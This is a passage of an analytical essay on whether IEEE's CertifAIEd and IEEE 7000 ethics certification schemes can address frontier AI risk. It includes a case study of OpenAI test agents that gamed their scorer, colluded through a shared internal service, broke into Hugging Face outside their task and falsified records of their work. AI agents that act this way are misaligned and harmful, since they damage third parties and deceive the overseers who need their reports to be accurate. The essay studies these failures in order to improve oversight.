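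Ethical judgements may be even harder to measure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on three experts who rated the safety of an AI system's responses in mental health. Only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Agreement was worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts held different principles about what AI should do in that setting, and when one scored a response high, others tended to score it low. Their disagreement was not simply due to careless reading of a shared standard.

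If CertifAIEd assessors disagree because the wording is loose, better guidance and IEEE's training could fix much of the problem. If they disagree on principle, as the mental health experts did, training will help less, although there is far less to disagree about in an e-mail sorter than in a conversation with someone in distress. IEEE could find out how much assessors disagree fairly easily, by giving ten of them the same Case for Ethics and publishing how many would pass the product.

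### From one mark to several scores

IEEE's more recent work replaces the single verdict with grades. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced the Joint Specification V1.0 for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. It produced the specification with the German electrical engineers' association VDE, the French research institute IRT SystemX, and Positive AI. The specification combines Positive AI's own framework for assessing AI with CertifAIEd and an earlier VDE document.

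It grades a system on six principles. Transparency, fairness, and the handling of privacy and data are close to CertifAIEd's suites. The other three are human control, safety and technical reliability, and effects on society and the environment.

The six scores omit accountability, even though it was the subject of the only suite that IEEE applied in Vienna. It was added as a seventh score when the specification went to an IEEE working group to become a formal standard, P8000.1. The group approved its first draft in April 2026, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 8000 Working Group*. The association's project page, *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness*, gives June 2026 as the authorisation date and lists the standard as still in development.

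Separate scores would fix a defect of the present mark, which does not show a buyer which suites a product has passed. But the reliability of a grade depends on the assessor's judgement, and a finer scale gives assessors more opportunities to differ. Settling what counts as evidence for each grade and how the grades combine would help more. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), the document behind the Joint Specification, includes rules for combining scores. With a rule like that, the bank's two assessors would at least know whether a weak appeals process is enough to make the overall score low or can be offset by higher scores elsewhere.

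The planned standard also lets assessors select criteria that fit "regional norms, legal systems, and cultural values". This is reasonable, since laws differ, but it makes scores harder to compare. The same high fairness score might rest on different criteria in two countries, and a buyer would have to look up both sets.

The IEEE Standards Association says that MISSION KI, a German national AI initiative, used the Joint Specification to develop its own testing standards. VDE (2025) announced the resulting quality standard, for low-risk AI systems, along with an online testing portal. This adoption suggests that the specification's structure is practical, but it is not evidence that two assessors using it would give the same grades.

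### Fixed values or open ones

Measuring the criteria better would not help if they were the wrong criteria. Spiekermann argues that any fixed list of values is likely to miss what matters most in a particular case. She cites a survey of 84 such lists, in which the most widely accepted values were transparency, fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), accountability and privacy. She regards these as "hygiene factors" that every system should respect, and thinks it would be a major step forward if they all did, but she objects to treating a system as ethical because it satisfies the list.

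Her example is two voice assistants in 2017. When a user in the United States told Amazon's Alexa that they were sad, it replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them. The Russian company Yandex's assistant replied to the same remark that nobody had said life was fun. The first answer expresses compassion and the second mental toughness, and neither value is on the usual lists. Because the assistants have millions of users, including children, the choice between these answers could affect how people learn to deal with sadness.

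The objection applies closely to CertifAIEd, though Spiekermann does not mention it. CertifAIEd's four product suites cover four of the five values in the survey, if algorithmic bias counts as fairness. A voice assistant could pass all four with either reply.

The JRC raised the opposite problem with IEEE 7000. Because the standard can accommodate different sets of values, a company can follow it correctly and still choose values that do not address the risks the law covers. The reviewers wanted a European version to give priority to health, safety and fundamental rights. They acknowledged that IEEE 7000 already tells users to put legal requirements first, which is a good reply where the law is strong. In the fashion shop, privacy comes first because of the legal check, so Spiekermann's method also relies on a fixed list, one that legislators wrote. The JRC's objection still holds where the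 law sets no requirements, as with the voice assistants.

An obvious response is to use both instruments. The suites would set a minimum that no team could remove, and IEEE 7000 would identify the values specific to the product. Together they would catch some failures that either would miss alone. A team in a country with weak privacy law might rank privacy last, but the privacy suite would still apply if the profiling called for it. A team using only the suites might never consider whether its voice assistant should be kind.

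The combination could also make the criteria more measurable. If the bank had used IEEE 7000 and consulted rejected applicants, it might have learned that they needed an answer within ten days and recorded ten days as a testable limit. The assessor could then check that number instead of interpreting "efficiently".

Both objections would still partly apply, though. IEEE has no suite for compassion or helpfulness, so if one of those were the most important value, no certifier would check it. The company also sets its own thresholds, so a bank that found a threshold of ten days inconvenient could set it at sixty. The suites give limited protection against this, because some of their criteria refer back to the company's own values. For example, IEEE's transparency specification requires a company to map the product's ethical profile to the organisation's "ethical policies and values", which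 a company with poor values could still do.

An assessor could partly close this gap by asking the people the company consulted whether its priorities reflect what they said. The specification lists as evidence interviews with employees, agents, business partners, suppliers and, "where relevant", clients. It does not mention people who are affected by a product but are not clients of the company that runs it.

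## Whether the schemes bear on the risks of frontier AI

Even with better criteria and a wider choice of values, CertifAIEd would still examine one product in a known setting. Critics who worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, think this is the wrong thing to examine. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running programs or browsing the web.

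A model may have a dangerous capability unrelated to its intended use, such as skill at breaking into computers. It may behave differently in tests than it does elsewhere. An agent may also go beyond its instructions. All of this can happen inside the developer's own systems, before there is any product to certify.

IEEE 7000 has a related limit, since it works best when the builders know where the system will be used. The Joint Research Centre said the standard suits some systems less well, such as general-purpose AI. It did not count this against the standard, because the draft AI Act also tied risk to a system's intended purpose. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that no team could consult everyone the model might affect.

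IEEE 7000 mainly covers the early stages, when a team explores and develops a concept, and the reviewers wanted more on deployment and later monitoring. This gap matters more for frontier models than for most products, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

Cihon and colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that AI at or above human level in many domains "might not be a viable object of certification", because people might be unable to make the corrections an assessment required. They suggested instead certifying AI research programmes while humans are still in command. This could reassure rival developers about each other's precautions. If governments were building the AI, an international scheme could resemble the monitoring of nuclear materials.

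Their argument depends on whether people can still correct a system, not on how clever it is. An AI that beats every human at mathematics can still be certified if its operators can change it or switch it off. But the case for the proposal to certify research programmes doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving, since serious incidents already happen during developers' own tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

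In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some of these agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They ran joint projects to fool the automated scorer, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 later took part in the attack, even though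 agents recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early report in The Decoder, said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

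The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they reached their answers. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

### What CertifAIEd would have required

The IEEE Standards Association describes the product programme as assessing the ethics of an "application". OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, with no customers to rely on a certification mark, so the break-in was not a failure of CertifAIEd. But if OpenAI had submitted the whole test set-up for certification, an assessor who recognised how much harm hacking agents could do would have applied the full set of requirements.

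Some of them fit the case well. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) includes an early warning system for AI that learns or changes, and an emergency response mechanism for random and systematic errors. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. An alarm that detected this would have given staff about two days to stop the run. An assessor could have helped by asking what would trigger the alarm and who would respond to it at night.

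Other criteria would have been harder to apply. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) lists "complete confidence in total system behavior" among the things that support transparency, and suggests gaining it by simulating or examining hypothetical scenarios in advance. Vienna's utility could come close to that confidence by running thousands of old e-mails through its sorter. OpenAI would have had to imagine hundreds of agents pooling their work through a service built for something else. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so even careful tests of single agents would not have shown what the group could do.

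OpenAI would rightly have been denied a certificate under a strict reading of the requirement, but under a loose reading it could have passed by listing the scenarios it had thought of.

The transparency suite also lists "behavioral obfuscation", meaning attempts to deceive people, as a threat. This category covers the falsified records, but an assessor would have struggled to detect such behavior in advance. The suite's logging requirement helps only if the system cannot alter its own logs.

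A Case for Ethics has a similar weakness, because it consists of evidence the applicant collects. OpenAI could honestly have written that its agents were isolated, because it intended them to be. Someone would have had to try to break the isolation to find out otherwise, and the four-step procedure in IEEE's flyer doesn't include such a test.

IEEE 7000 might have suited the test set-up better than it suits the models, because the test's setting was well defined. Its risk-based design would have made the team consider what could break the isolation. A good security team would do that anyway, so the standard might mainly have added a record of who accepted the remaining risk.

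### What governs frontier developers

Frontier developers rely heavily on safety frameworks they write themselves. These typically list dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. They fit the risks of frontier AI better than CertifAIEd does, because they concern the model itself and can apply before release. But they are also voluntary, and the company that writes the framework usually judges whether it has complied. Calo's objection to self-regulation therefore applies at least as strongly to them as to CertifAIEd, where a separate certifier grants the full mark.

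Outside evaluators provide some independence. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more. This was much stronger evidence than the minutes and screenshots in Vienna's file. But there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

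OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting the report, but it stood by its findings. A certifier that depends on companies for fees faces a similar pressure to METR, which depends on them for access.

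METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. A routine process would be better than inviting researchers in after a crisis, but without a legal duty a company could still decline to take part.

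The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026. Developers that offer their models in the EU cannot opt out, so these powers come closer to what Calo wanted. But product law mostly takes effect when a product goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. Legal powers will address this kind of risk only if they also cover what developers do before release.

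Voluntary standards may still be useful for frontier AI. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts risk-management standards to these models. CertifAIEd fits frontier AI badly because it certifies applications, which a standard does not have to do.

### The defence that most people meet AI in ordinary products

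A good defence of CertifAIEd is that it was built for systems in use, which are where most people encounter AI. The accountability specification lists transport, healthcare, finance and public services as its high-risk settings. It also warns that people may rely on AI too much and stop questioning it. Someone whose loan application is rejected by a bank's system needs a fair appeal, regardless of how well OpenAI isolates its agents.

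This defence gets weaker as companies build ordinary products on frontier models. Suppose the bank replaces its old system with an agent that reads each application, looks up records and writes to the applicant. An assessor can still examine the appeals process. But another company trained the underlying model, and the bank may know little about it beyond what that company publishes. The accountability suite extends to supply chains and third parties, so the assessor has grounds to ask about the model. If the developer updates the model after certification, the certificate may no longer describe the product accurately.

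### Hessami's work on agents

Hessami has since worked on some of the risks that CertifAIEd leaves out, though not in reply to its critics. *Safer Agentic AI*, by Nell Watson and Hessami, has chapters on deceptive and power-seeking AI, conflict between agents, and superintelligence. Watson chaired the group that wrote CertifAIEd's transparency criteria.

The book builds on guidelines from a group of volunteer experts, with Watson as chair and Hessami again as "process architect". Watson and Hessami use the same method as the CertifAIEd suites, with nine drivers and seven inhibitors. Three of the drivers bear directly on the Hugging Face case:

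- "Goal termination" calls for protocols for finishing a task and retiring a system.
- "Transparency" calls for clear, interpretable rationales for the AI's reasoning.
- "Contextual understanding" calls for control mechanisms that hold up across the settings in which an agent works.

Goal termination may be the most useful of these. OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways to cheat on tasks they could not complete, and a good protocol would have given them an acceptable way to stop and report the problem. The transparency driver is also useful in practice, since METR used the agents' written reasoning to work out why they attacked. But the falsified transcripts are a reason not to rely on an agent's own account alone.

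*A blueprint for safer agentic AI adoption*, an article from the book's publisher, Kogan Page, draws on the group's work. It warns of "specification gaming", in which an AI meets the literal terms of its goal in a way nobody wanted, and of failures that spread through connected systems, such as the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash". Both are real hazards of agents, and specification gaming is close to what OpenAI's agents were attempting.

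Neither the publisher nor the project's website names an organisation that has adopted the guidelines or reports a test of them. Expert endorsements, including a foreword by the computer scientist Wendy Hall, do not replace evidence of use or testing. The website's phrase "proper protocols" leaves as much to an assessor's judgement as "adequate" does in the CertifAIEd criteria. Goal termination would not be hard to test. Researchers could give agents some impossible tasks, with and without the protocol, and count how many stopped and said so.

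### IEEE's newer projects

IEEE has also authorised several standards on generative AI and agents, but they are still in development. The closest to the critics' concerns is the *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* (2023), whose scope includes malicious use, an "AI race" and "rogue AI's". *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) is the first in a series of papers intended to inform the standard.

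Other projects are for organisations that build or use the technology. In 2023 the IEEE Standards Association approved one on security and privacy in generative models. IEEE's *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) would help organisations manage risk as they develop and apply such systems. IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) would set technical requirements for agents in commercial use.

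The most specific plan is IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* (2026), on generative and agentic AI in business software. It would measure how often a system makes unsupported claims and how often each kind of failure occurs, including an agent's misuse of tools. It would also require logs that trace an action to the prompt that led to it, continuous monitoring, and referral to a person when the system's confidence is low. These measures are much closer to Hessami's SMART ideal than most of CertifAIEd's published criteria are.

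But the project excludes "multi-step autonomous planning controls" and mechanisms for correcting an agent's behaviour. A separate project on chatbots, which IEEE (2026) approved in February, excludes deliberate misuse by users, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making weapons. Narrow scopes like these may help a working group finish, and a business that wants reliable accounting software may not need more. However, they leave out some of the most important risks of frontier AI. OpenAI's agents planned and coordinated over several days, and the business software standard will not specify controls on that kind of planning.
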